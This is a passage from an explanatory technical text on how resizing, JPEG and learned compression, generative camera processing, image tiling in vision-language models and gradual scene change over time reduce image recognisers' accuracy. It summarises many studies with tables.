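The combined figures are close to a worst case because the team combined the most harmful options. For ResNet-50, the figures also include the effect of a different rounding rule inside the network, which alone caused a 1.2-point drop. Using 16-bit floating-point numbers made practically no difference to any network. Larger networks usually lost less, but the two transformer families in the benchmark were more sensitive to colour conversion than the convolutional networks.

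### How shrinking creates false stripes

Resizing can add patterns that were never in the scene. Take a row of 20 pixels with stripes two pixels wide, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

A program has to shrink it to four pixels. The simplest way is to keep every fifth pixel, starting with the first, which gives

0 0 1 1.

Five narrow pairs of stripes have become a single broad pair. This effect is called aliasing, and a recogniser has no way to tell the false stripes from real ones. If the program instead averages each group of five pixels, it gets

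0.4 0.4 0.6 0.6.

The false stripes now have a fifth of their former contrast. A wider average that gives more weight to the middle pixels produces values of 0.52, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.48, which is almost even grey. Smoothing largely prevents false stripes from replacing the real ones, which are lost either way because they are too fine for four pixels to show.

Without smoothing, the result also depends on which pixel the program keeps. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) shows this with a 6 by 6 pixel test pattern. Pillow and OpenCV, two common image libraries, both offer a method called nearest-neighbor resizing, but when they used it to shrink the pattern, Pillow's result was completely black and OpenCV's was completely white.

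The effect is also visible in photographs, though their patterns are less regular. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) compares portraits that different libraries shrank from 1024 to 299 pixels. Hair and glasses looked rougher with TensorFlow's and PyTorch's bilinear resizing than with Pillow's bicubic method, which smooths the image first.

*SysNoise* shows what this does to a recogniser. The team trained a ResNet-50 with each resizing method and tested it with the others.

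| Resizing in training | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with OpenCV bilinear | Tested with OpenCV nearest pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6% | 75.3% | 72.1% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8% | 76.7% | 75.2% |
| OpenCV nearest pixel | 74.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Random mixture | 76.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |

Switching from Pillow's bilinear resizing to OpenCV's nearest-pixel resizing lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. About 4.0 of those points come from the shift. The nearest-pixel images are hardly any harder in themselves, since a network trained on them scored 76.1% on them. Pillow's and OpenCV's bilinear methods also differ by more than a point. Pillow's averages over a wider area the more it shrinks an image, while OpenCV's always uses the four nearest pixels.

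Choosing the method at random during training removed most of the loss with almost no drawback. Adapting the network during use increased the loss. With TENT, which adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident, ResNet-50's average loss from a new decoder rose from 1.0 to 4.8 points. The team suspects that such small shifts give TENT too little to correct.

### Cameras that invent detail

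The steps described so far mostly rearrange or remove what the sensor recorded. Some phones now also use generative AI in their ISPs, mainly for digital zoom and night photographs. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can change what a picture shows. A network trained to match the correct pixels as closely as possible tends to produce blurry results when detail is missing. Training it to produce realistic pictures makes the results sharper, but the network may fill the gaps with plausible detail that is wrong.

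In some examples, processing changed the letters "GQB" on a number plate to "608", and "mail" in a distant line of text to "mall". Brightening a dark picture made a QR code unreadable. This kind of error is hard to fix in the recogniser, because even if it read the processed picture perfectly, it would still report the wrong number plate.

Masud and colleagues picked some of these examples by hand and produced their test pictures with publicly available enhancement networks, not a commercial phone's software. They also didn't measure a recogniser's accuracy. Their work is good evidence that generative enhancement can change letters and faces, but it doesn't show how often phones do this. They propose saving a small, 180-kilobyte network with each photograph, which can approximately restore the unenhanced picture. Only the camera can create this network, because doing so requires the original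 when the picture is taken.

### Resizing inside multimodal models

Models that answer questions about pictures have their own resizing rules. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), LFM2 processes a picture whole if it has no more pixels than a 512 by 512 square, and cuts larger pictures into tiles of that size. A tiny change in a picture's size can therefore determine whether the model processes it whole or in tiles.

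In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such switches affect models' answers by comparing pairs of pictures that differed by one pixel in height or width. In some pairs, this pixel changed the tiling or the grid of image tokens (the units in which the model receives the picture). Across seven models and four sets of questions, answers changed between right and wrong 5.6 percentage points more often in these pairs than in the others. In one example, a single-pixel difference in height reduced the number of tiles from four to two, and the answer changed from "24" to "1".

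The switch changes both the pixels and their arrangement, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately in four of the models. Changing the arrangement for the same picture flipped more answers than changing the picture by a pixel. In 59% of the 300 arrangement-caused errors they examined, the model could still read out the correct information when told exactly what to read, so it had received the detail but failed to use it.

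In other cases, resizing removes the detail before the image reaches the model. *MM-OptBench* (2026) tested three models on setting up optimisation problems from pictures at several sizes. Their average accuracy was 16.1% at full size and 15.6% when the width and height were 60% of the original. It dropped to 11.0% at 40% and 2.4% at 20%, as the details became too small to read.

Online services often shrink pictures without telling the user. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) found that a car 20 pixels wide in an 8000 by 6000 pixel photograph is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude. They measured the smallest capital letters each model could read half the time, then asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. For the last column, they sent an overview and up to nine overlapping tiles.

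| Model | Readable letters, 1024-pixel image | Readable letters, 8000-pixel image | Accuracy, photo as is | Accuracy, tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 pixels | 14.4 pixels | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 pixels | 12.0 pixels | 72.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 pixels | 13.2 pixels | 68.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 pixels | rejected | 50.7% | 83.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored low mostly because OpenAI's default setting keeps photographs at full size but rejects very large ones. When the service accepted the photograph, the model answered 79.0% of the questions correctly.

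Shrinking explains only part of the gain from tiles for the Claude models. On photographs that Claude received at full size, tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On those that Claude shrank, they added 16.8 and 17.2 points. Vohra and Xu think tiles also help because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports that replacing tiles with pictures at their original size lowered scores on two tests of reading text. The team noticed that tiling had sometimes enlarged small pictures considerably.

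The models also differed in how they handled a missing detail. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photograph. Given the whole photograph, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer to 43 to 48% of these questions, and the two Claude models to 5 to 9%. A program using Claude can therefore send the whole photograph first and use tiles only if the reply expresses uncertainty. This method came within 1.4 points of the accuracy of always using tiles, with 62 to 70% as many image tokens.

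## JPEG and other lossy compression

JPEG makes files smaller by rounding off detail that people hardly notice. Like a new resizing routine, it causes a processing shift, but it discards information on purpose. A single numerical quality setting controls how much is lost.

### How JPEG works

1. Colour conversion: the encoder replaces red, green and blue with a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which record how far blue and red differ from the brightness.
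2. Chroma subsampling: people see colour less sharply than brightness, so the encoder can store fewer colour values. *Image Manipulation Specifications on Social Networking Services for Encryption-then-Compression Systems* (2018) describes three settings. The strongest, 4:2:0, halves the width and height of the colour grids, so four neighbouring pixels need 6 values instead of 12.
3. Blocks: the encoder cuts each grid into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value.
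4. Discrete cosine transform: it rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine.
5. Quantisation: it divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.
6. Lossless coding: it lists the numbers from coarse patterns to fine ones, so that zeros form long runs, and gives short codes to common sequences.

With f(x,y) for the values in a block, the strength, or coefficient, of a pattern is

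F(u,v) = ¼ c(u) c(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16],

where x, y, u and v run from 0 to 7, c(0) is 1/√2 and every other c is 1. The transform itself loses nothing, since 64 coefficients replace 64 values and a decoder can reverse it. Almost all the loss comes from subsampling and quantisation.

In the standard table for brightness, the pattern with one and a half waves across the block has a step of 16. If its coefficient is 37, the encoder rounds 37/16 to 2 and stores that, and the decoder restores 2 × 16 = 32. The quality setting rescales the table. In libjpeg, a widely used JPEG library, quality 50 uses the standard steps, and quality 10 makes them five times as large.

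| Quality | Step | Stored number | Restored coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| 50 | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

A coefficient is rounded to zero if it is smaller than half its step. Here, a coefficient of 37 represents stripes that lighten and darken the block by about 6 of the 256 brightness levels, and these stripes disappear at quality 10. Finer patterns have larger steps. The finest has a step of 99 at quality 50, so a coefficient of 37 for that pattern would be rounded to zero even at that quality.

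This rounding causes three kinds of damage. Blocking appears because the encoder rounds each block separately. At quality 10, a block's average brightness can change only in steps of 10 levels, so a smooth sky breaks up into squares. Ringing is a set of faint ripples beside a sharp edge. It appears because the edge is made of many fine waves that must cancel out on either side, and rounding upsets that cancellation. Texture such as fur or grass consists largely of weak, fine patterns, so rounding removes much of it.

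Losses should therefore be largest for dog breeds, fabrics, small objects and text, and smallest for large objects with a distinctive outline, such as buses. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the network MobileNetV2 recognised a corgi in the original photograph but labelled it a Norwich terrier at quality 10.

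### Lost information and mismatch

A recognition model can fail on a compressed image because compression removed information it needs, or because the image looks different from its training images. Katakol, Elbarashy and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Learning and Inference with Compressed Images*, separate these two causes by varying whether the training and test images are original or compressed.

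| Training pictures | Test pictures | Evidence missing in the test? | Mismatch? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | No | No | Most experiments |
| Original | Compressed | Yes | Yes | A phone sends photographs to a server |
| Compressed | Original | No | Yes | Cars upload compressed training pictures but analyse their own camera's output |
| Compressed | Compressed | Yes | No | The server's training pictures get the same compression as the phone's |

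If O stands for original and C for compressed, the earlier formula for A(source, target) splits the loss in the phone example in two:

A(O,O) − A(O,C) = [A(O,O) − A(C,C)] + [A(C,C) − A(O,C)].

The first bracket estimates the loss from destroyed information. The second estimates the loss from mismatch, which training on compressed pictures can remove. Here, compression itself makes the pictures harder.

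Katakol and colleagues define the information that compression destroys as I(X,Y) − I(X̂,Y), where X is the original picture, X̂ the compressed one and Y the correct answer. The mutual information I measures how much seeing a picture reduces uncertainty about the answer. Since software calculates X̂ from X alone, X̂ cannot reduce this uncertainty more than X does, and a network that receives only X̂ cannot recover the lost information. The amount lost depends on the task. If compression makes a number plate unreadable, a network can still find the car.

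They tested this with networks that label every pixel of a street photograph, and with two codecs (compression methods) other than JPEG: BPG, which comes from video compression, and MSH, which is a neural network. The table gives mean intersection over union for MSH files about 1/215 the size of lossless ones.

| Training and test pictures | All classes | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
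| Original, original | 78.2 | 72.0 | 81.9 |
| Compressed, original | 69.6 | 63.7 | 73.0 |
| Compressed, compressed | 68.1 | 57.6 | 74.2 |

Compression on both sides lowered the score by 14.4 points for small objects, such as people and traffic signs, and by 7.7 points for large ones. This fits the expectation that compression removes fine detail first.

A network trained on compressed street pictures scored slightly higher overall on originals than on pictures compressed to match its training. With BPG at a similar file size, the gap was larger, with 71.5 on originals and 67.6 on matching pictures. A car maker with only compressed training pictures therefore shouldn't compress the car's camera images just to match them. But on a set of drone photographs, where objects fill more of the picture, matching the compression in training and use worked better. Differences of a point or two mean little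 in the street experiment, because the score for the train class jumped from 42.8 to 75.3 between two neighbouring file sizes, which was enough to move the average by 1.7 points.

### Accuracy at each JPEG quality

Ehrlich and colleagues tested how JPEG compression affects networks trained on ordinary photographs. They compressed the test photographs at qualities from 10 to 90 before cropping and resizing them, as a real service would. Their study covers classification, detection and segmentation, whereas the JPEG test in ImageNet-C covers only classification.

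| Quality | EfficientNet-B3 | MobileNetV2 | Average of nine classifiers | Faster R-CNN (detection) | HRNetV2 (segmentation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 70.7% | 75.8% | 35.4 | 40.6 |
| 90 | 83.8% | 70.9% | 75.8% | 35.3 | 40.5 |
| 70 | 83.1% | 70.2% | 75.3% | 34.7 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 82.7% | 69.5% | 74.7% | 34.0 | 39.0 |
| 30 | 82.0% | 67.9% | 73.5% | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| 20 | 81.1% | 65.6% | 71.8% | 30.0 | 35.2 |
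| 10 | 77.2% | 57.2% | 65.1% | 20.4 | 25.0 |

The fall becomes steep below quality 20. The average classifier loses only 1.1 points by quality 50 and 4.0 by quality 20, then another 6.7 between 20 and 10. The losses roughly follow how visible the damage is to people. *RECAP* (2026), a study of vision-language models, describes the damage as almost imperceptible at quality 70, subtle at 30 and pronounced at 10.

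Compression lowers scores more on tasks that require locating objects than on classification. At quality 10, the detector lost over 40% of its score, while the average classifier lost 14%. About half of the detector's errors at that quality were objects it missed altogether.

The pictures in the "original" row were already compressed, because ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files, usually of reasonable quality. The networks had therefore learned from mildly compressed pictures, which may be one reason why compression at quality 90 did no harm.

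### Remedies and their cost

If labelled training images are available, one can fine-tune the recogniser by training it further on compressed copies of them. Ehrlich and colleagues compressed each copy at a random JPEG quality between 10 and 90.

The alternative is to clean the picture before recognition. Ehrlich and colleagues tried a ready-made network for removing JPEG artefacts, and a version trained to suit the recogniser. If f is the recogniser, x the original, x̂ the compressed picture and c the cleaning network, they adjusted c to minimise

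‖f(x) − f(c(x̂))‖₁.

This makes the recogniser's output on the cleaned picture resemble its output on the original. It requires no labels and leaves f unchanged.

| Network | Original | Quality 10, no remedy | Ready-made cleaning | Targeted cleaning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 63.4% | 66.9% | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 84.0% | 77.2% | 75.9% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
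| Faster R-CNN | 35.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 29.1 |
| MobileNetV2 (segmentation) | 29.5 | 13.9 | 21.2 | 24.7 | 19.1 |

ResNet-50 lost 11.9 points of accuracy at quality 10, and fine-tuning recovered 9.8 of them. By the formula above, mismatch caused about 80% of the loss. That share is probably a little high, because fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 1.2 points at quality 90, where there was almost no loss to recover. Subtracting this general improvement lowers the share to about 70%.

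The first bracket is only an upper estimate of destroyed information, as the detector's results show. Fine-tuning recovered 8.7 of the 15.0 points the detector had lost, but targeted cleaning recovered 11.1 without changing the detector. The compressed pictures therefore still contained information that the fine-tuned detector had not learned to use.

Ehrlich and colleagues warn that fine-tuning reduces accuracy on uncompressed images. They don't report scores for fine-tuned networks on the originals, so the closest evidence comes from images saved at JPEG quality 90. Fine-tuning raised scores on these images for seven of the nine classifiers and all four networks that locate objects, but lowered them for all seven segmentation networks, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. Whether fine-tuning reduces accuracy therefore seems to depend on the task, or perhaps on how well the training settings suited the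 task.

Cleaning doesn't have this drawback if the program skips uncompressed files, but it makes recognition slower. Checking the file type can also miss compressed images, because a JPEG resaved as a PNG keeps all its artefacts. One cleaning network can serve several recognisers. A network trained for the small ResNet-18 raised ResNet-101's accuracy from 66.1% to 71.8% at JPEG quality 10, compared with 73.0% for one trained for ResNet-101 itself.

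### Recompression on social platforms

A picture from the web has often gone through JPEG several times. Saving it again with the same steps and block positions changes very little, because a restored coefficient of 32 is exactly two steps of 16. Different steps round the coefficients again. If a platform recompresses the quality-50 picture at quality 70, where the step is 10, the encoder stores 32/10 as 3 and the coefficient becomes 30. The error grows from 5 to 7, even though the second compression was milder. Cropping or resizing between saves also moves the block boundaries, which adds a second grid of artefacts.

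Platforms rarely publish their recompression rules, so researchers infer them by uploading pictures and downloading them again. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) lists Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, WhatsApp and Instagram as platforms that always recompress. *Grayscale-based Block Scrambling Image Encryption for Social Networking Services* (2018) reports that by then Twitter recompressed only pictures of quality 85 or higher, and saved them at 85, while Facebook recompressed every JPEG.

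*Robust image steganography against lossy JPEG compression based on embedding domain selection* (2023) gives a more specific rule for Facebook. If a picture was under 512 by 512 pixels and had a JPEG quality of at most 85, Facebook recompressed it at quality 71. The quality setting varied for other pictures. Some platforms also shrink pictures. In the tests of *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020), WhatsApp reduced large ones to 1600 by 900 pixels. Any of these rules may have changed since.

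These studies covered hidden messages, encryption and tracing a picture's origin, not recognition. Based on the accuracies above, compressing an image once at quality 70 to 85 should lower an ordinary classifier's accuracy by about half a point or less, so for small objects, shrinking the image probably matters more than compressing it.

Recompression can be much more harmful for detectors of generated pictures, which rely on faint traces in the pixels. Ehrlich and colleagues tested two such detectors. The first correctly classified 93.8% of patches in clean pictures but only 53.3% at JPEG quality 90, where guessing would give about 50%. The second still scored 99.8% at quality 90 but fell to 54.3% at quality 10. Cleaning the compressed pictures reduced the second detector's accuracy to 50% at every quality, presumably because it also removed the traces. Fine-tuning that detector raised its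 accuracy at quality 10 to 89.7%.

### Learned codecs and plausible detail

A learned codec replaces JPEG's fixed wave patterns with a neural network. An encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers and rounds them, and a decoder rebuilds the picture. Training minimises

R + λD,

where R is the number of bits, D is the difference between the rebuilt picture and the original, and λ sets how much accuracy matters compared with size. MSH works in this way. At small sizes, such codecs produce blur instead of blocks, because a smooth average is the safest guess for detail they can't store.

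Generative codecs also require the decoded image to look realistic, so their decoders replace lost detail with invented texture. As with cameras that invent detail, the image can look sharp and undamaged even where it is wrong.

Invented texture can still be useful in training, because a network needs realistic detail to learn from, even if that detail doesn't match the original picture. Katakol and colleagues used a generative network to restore compressed training pictures, then tested on originals. At the smallest MSH size, the segmentation score rose from 69.6 to 74.3, although the restored pictures differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the compressed ones did. With a restoration network trained for pixel accuracy, the score reached only 71.6.

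Reading text depends on exact detail. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, compared eleven codecs on nine open vision-language models. At 0.21 bits per pixel, one of these models, Qwen-Chat-7B, scored 453 out of 1,000 on questions about text with the learned codec ELIC and 366 with the generative codec MS-ILLM. On captions, at about 0.1 bits per pixel, MS-ILLM scored higher, with 95.2 against 88.3 for ELIC.

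However, generative codecs are not always worse for text. The model scored 327 with RDEIC, another generative codec, at about 0.11 bits per pixel, and 336 with ELIC at a slightly larger size. With JPEG, it scored only 173, even at 0.53 bits per pixel. *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* (2025) suggests that ELIC's distortion harms counting more than reading text or understanding a scene.

### Tests of vision-language models

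Zhang and colleagues also split the performance loss of a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, into a part due to destroyed information and a part due to mismatch. They trained its image encoder further on images compressed with each codec and attributed whatever performance this recovered to mismatch. POPE's questions test whether a model can tell if an object is in the image, while SEED-Bench's multiple-choice questions cover topics such as counting, position and text.

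| Test and codec | Original | Compressed | After further training | Information lost (at most) | Mismatch (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, JPEG | 86.2 | 49.9 | 79.4 | 6.8 | 29.5 |
| POPE, MS-ILLM | 86.2 | 61.4 | 74.0 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| SEED-Bench, JPEG | 73.8 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| SEED-Bench, MS-ILLM | 73.8 | 56.1 | 58.6 | 15.3 | 2.4 |

Further training recovered about 80% of the performance lost to JPEG compression on POPE but less than 30% on SEED-Bench. A plausible reason is that heavy compression preserves evidence that a dog is present better than it preserves the number of dogs or the writing on a collar. Larger models in the same family did not consistently lose less than smaller ones.

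These JPEG results come from quality settings 1 to 6, far below any that social platforms are known to use. They show the effects of compression that nearly ruins the image, so they provide little evidence about everyday JPEGs.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a single image encoder to handle several codecs. They trained it to produce the same features from a compressed picture that the original encoder produces from the uncompressed one, and gave it the codec and compression level as an extra input. With JPEG, the new encoder raised the POPE score of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B by an average of 12.6 points, or 11.9 without the extra input, so most of the gain came from the training itself. On text, it added 52.5 points out of 1,000 with JPEG but only 1.3 with the generative codec StableCodec, either because StableCodec had destroyed the letters or because the training pictures did not include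 that codec. Without the extra input, the new encoder could lower scores on lightly compressed pictures.

Zhang and colleagues left out proprietary models because of the expense. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) included two proprietary models in a test of JPEG compression at qualities 75 and 10, but asked about the font, size, style and colour of text, not what it said. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on clean pictures, lost up to 10.2 points under JPEG. The weaker Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% under every kind of damage tested, including blur and noise. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the better model relies on fine details of the letters, which compression destroys.

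GPT-5.2 scored 53.5% on clean pictures and 61.8% under mild compression. Zhou and colleagues suggest that JPEG smoothed away distracting noise, but the improvement may not be real. In their main test, GPT-5.2 scored 59.9% on clean pictures, which would make the gain only 1.9 points. They attribute such differences between clean scores to variation in the service's answers between runs.

Changes in JPEG compression that people can't see can alter how models rank on a benchmark. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian et al., 2025) found this when testing nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, on pictures with marked points. In one task, the model had to say which of two points was closer to the camera. The same changes had no significant effect on MME, a more conventional test. Models with nearly equal scores can swap places when a few answers change,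 so a new ranking does not imply a large loss of accuracy. The markers may contribute to the effect, since chroma subsampling blurs a small red dot more than a grey one.

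## Scenes and objects that change over time

A traffic camera's pictures will change even if its lens, firmware and JPEG setting stay the same for ten years, because night falls, snow covers the road and people buy new cars. This is non-stationary data generation, in which the distribution of scenes and labels, P_t(S,Y), changes while the measurement m and the processing p stay the same. A test on this year's pictures therefore estimates only this year's accuracy.

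### Four patterns of change

| Pattern | What happens to P_t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | It repeats after a fixed period τ, so P_{t+τ} ≈ P_t | Day and night |
| Progressive | Each step is small, but the distance from the start keeps growing | Car designs |
| Abrupt | It changes a great deal between one step and the next | A snowfall |
| Recurring | It returns to an earlier state, but at no fixed time | Fog |

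One change can fit several patterns. A snowfall is abrupt but recurs roughly every winter, and dusk is a gradual part of a daily cycle. The pattern also depends on how often the camera takes a picture. Dusk looks gradual in pictures taken every three minutes and abrupt in pictures taken every twelve hours.

Whether a change recurs determines what a developer can do about it. Training pictures from one full day cover most of a daily cycle, but no collection made in 1954 could include the cars of 1990. If a condition recurs, what the recogniser learned about it last time is worth keeping. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of a cyclic shift, since training pictures taken at noon will resemble pictures from the next noon more than those from the midnight in between.

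### New looks and new meanings

An electric car without a grille is still a car, so only the appearance of the class, P_t(S|Y), has changed. If annotators start to count vans as trucks, P_t(Y|S) has changed instead, which is concept shift. One way to tell the two apart is to have today's annotators label old pictures. If their labels match the original ones, the meaning of the classes has not changed.

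A change in appearance can resemble a change in what a label means, though. Suppose girls make up 95% of the long-haired pupils in a school's photographs from 1930, but only 70% in those from 1973. The definition of "girl" hasn't changed, but long hair has become weaker evidence for that label, so a recogniser that relies on it will make more mistakes.

### A traffic camera and fifty years of cars

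Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko (2014), in *Continuous Manifold Based Adaptation for Evolving Visual Domains*, tested a classifier on pictures that a fixed traffic camera took every three minutes. The task was to detect whether any car was in or approaching an intersection. The classifier had labels for only 50 consecutive pictures, covering two and a half hours, and then classified pictures from the next 24 hours or the next five days, one at a time. The cars were too small for a standard detector, which found none in the first 50 pictures, so the classifier used GIST features, 512 numbers that summarise the layout of a whole scene. The camera also switched to infrared at night, so the type of image changed as well as the scene.

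The method assumes that pictures from one period vary mainly along a few directions in feature space, which span a subspace. Let U hold these directions for the labelled pictures, and V_t those for pictures from around time t. The program processes each new picture z_t as follows.

1. It adjusts V_t to fit the new picture by minimising r(V_{t−1}, V_t) + ‖z_t − V_t V_tᵀ z_t‖². The second term measures the part of the picture that the subspace misses, and r penalises a large move away from the previous subspace.
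2. It aligns the two subspaces, which gives the transform W_t = U Uᵀ V_t V_tᵀ.
3. It compares z_t with each labelled picture x by calculating xᵀ W_t z_t, and the classifier chooses a label from these similarities.

Kulis, Saenko and Darrell had used the same form of similarity to compare different signals, but they learned W from labels in both domains. Here W_t needs no target labels and changes with every picture. The similarity xᵀ W_t z_t is the dot product of U Uᵀ x and V_t V_tᵀ z_t, so the program discards whatever lies outside each period's main directions and compares the rest.

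The penalty r reflects an assumption that the subspace changes gradually. One image is far too little data to estimate a subspace from scratch, so the previous subspace has to be nearly right. After a sudden snowfall, the estimate would be wrong for a while, and Hoffman and colleagues left such abrupt changes to future work.

The table gives average precision with GIST features.

| Classifier and test period | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
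|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, 24 hours | 74.4 | 78.5 |
| Support vector machine, 5 days | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| Nearest neighbour, 24 hours | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| Nearest neighbour, 5 days | 71.2 | 78.6 |

Adaptation helped in every row. The one-day gains are not much larger than the uncertainty, which is about 3 points for most of those scores. The five-day gain for the support vector machine is better evidence because the two scores behind it are uncertain by only 0.6 and 1.4 points.

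Without adaptation, the support vector machine scored 6 points higher over five days than over the first day, while the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 5 points lower, so scores did not consistently fall with time. Both test periods consist of whole days and so contain the same share of night, which leaves weather, traffic or chance as likely explanations. Average precision also tends to rise when more of the pictures contain cars, even if the classifier is no better at finding them.

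In the second experiment, which tested gradual change, Hoffman and colleagues collected 30 to 40 pictures of cars and trucks for each model year from 1950 to 2000. They trained classifiers on the pictures from 1950–54 and tested them on the later years in order. With features from a deep network trained on ImageNet, adaptation raised the support vector machine's accuracy from 85.9% to 89.7%. It lowered the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 84.6% to 82.0%, perhaps because that classifier relies on small differences between individual pictures that adaptation discards.

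These results don't show how much the new designs reduced accuracy, because no classifier was trained on later vehicles for comparison. Some of the errors may be unrelated to design. Every version labelled vans and covered pickups as cars, and Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that the right class for a van is debatable.

### Portraits, web photographs and simulated weather

American school yearbooks offer a longer record. The Wild-Time benchmark uses them for one of its two image tasks, predicting gender from a portrait. The other is naming the land use in a satellite image. *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* (Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues, 2025) lists 37,189 portraits from 1930 to 2013 and 118,886 satellite images from 2002 to 2017. The satellites may have changed over those fifteen years as well as the ground, so a drop in accuracy on the land-use task could be partly due to a sensor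 shift.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, measured how much accuracy drops on later yearbook portraits. They trained a small network on the oldest 2,000 portraits, from 1905 to 1935. It correctly classified 98% of other portraits from those years, but only 75% of portraits from 1969 to 1973.

Pégeot and colleagues built a broader collection, VCT-107, from 951,176 Flickr photographs in 107 classes. They divided the photographs into five two-year periods between 2007 and 2020. Annotators used the same written definition of each class for every period, so the labels should mean the same throughout. The team froze several pretrained networks and trained only a final classification layer on 200 photographs per class from one period. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy on any other period, for networks of similar size.

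| Pretraining | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 9.0% |
| DINOv2 (pictures without labels) | 7.2% |
| ImageNet, 21,000 classes | 6.7% |
| CLIP (pictures with text) | 5.5% |

With DINOv2, the average loss on other periods was 3.8%. The average is fairer than the maximum because each period is the test set equally often, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Losses generally grew with the number of years between training and test pictures, whether the test pictures were older or newer.

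Flickr's users and their cameras also changed over these years. Natural classes help show how much this matters, because a lion looked the same in 2020 as in 2007 but people photographed it with newer cameras. Losses were smallest for natural classes and largest for human-made objects, which suggests that new designs also contribute to the losses. But household objects and clothing were also the hardest topics within a single period, so they may simply be more sensitive to any change.

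CLIP's result is encouraging, but CLIP and DINOv2 both came out after 2020, so their pretraining images may already have included designs from every period. The result therefore doesn't show how an image-text model handles objects newer than all its training data. Updating the final classifier with labelled images from each new period reduced the losses on past periods, but not on future ones.

A simulator can change the weather and light without changing the camera. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *SHIFT*, used one to make a driving dataset, then trained networks on clear daytime scenes and tested them under other conditions. Segmentation scores are mean intersection over union, and detection scores are mean average precision.

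| Condition | Segmentation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 |

Simulated rain lowered the segmentation score by 29 points but the detection score by only 5.6, so the same weather can harm one task much more than another. Sun and colleagues found similar trends in the real driving scenes of BDD100K, but the simulated rain is probably too harsh. On average, a segmentation network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 64.3 percentage points in simulated rain and by only 7.7 in real rain.

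### Labelling one step at a time

If the pictures change slowly, a model that works today should still label most of tomorrow's pictures correctly. Gradual self-training relies on this to adapt the model to the change without new labels.

1. Train a model on the labelled source pictures.
2. Use it to label the next group of pictures in time order.
3. Drop the pictures on which it is least confident. Kumar and colleagues dropped 10%.
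4. Train the model on the remaining pictures, with its own answers as the labels.
5. Repeat with the next group until the target is reached.

They compared this with using only the unlabelled target pictures, and with pooling the pictures from all the steps. A second task used handwritten digits, rotated by 0 to 5 degrees in the source and by 55 to 60 degrees in the target.

| Unlabelled pictures used | Yearbook portraits | Rotated digits |
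|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Target only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| All steps pooled | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| One step at a time | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The last two rows use the same pictures, so the gain between them comes from using them in order. The gain is 50 points on the rotated digits and 5 points on the portraits, where real change is less regular than a rotation.

The retraining step also needs regularisation, meaning limits on how freely the model can fit its data. The model's predictions already match the labels it generated, so retraining without these limits changes it little. When Kumar and colleagues removed the regularisation, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits and from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits.

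Adapting in small steps doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues tested another adaptation method on their simulated scenes, adapting either directly to the target condition or gradually, through milder versions of it. For night, the segmentation score rose from 42.8 to 45.3 with direct adaptation and to 47.3 with gradual adaptation. For rain, it rose from 54.6 to 61.0 directly and to 64.9 gradually. For fog, it fell from 62.4 to 59.1 directly and to 57.3 gradually.

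### How errors grow from step to step

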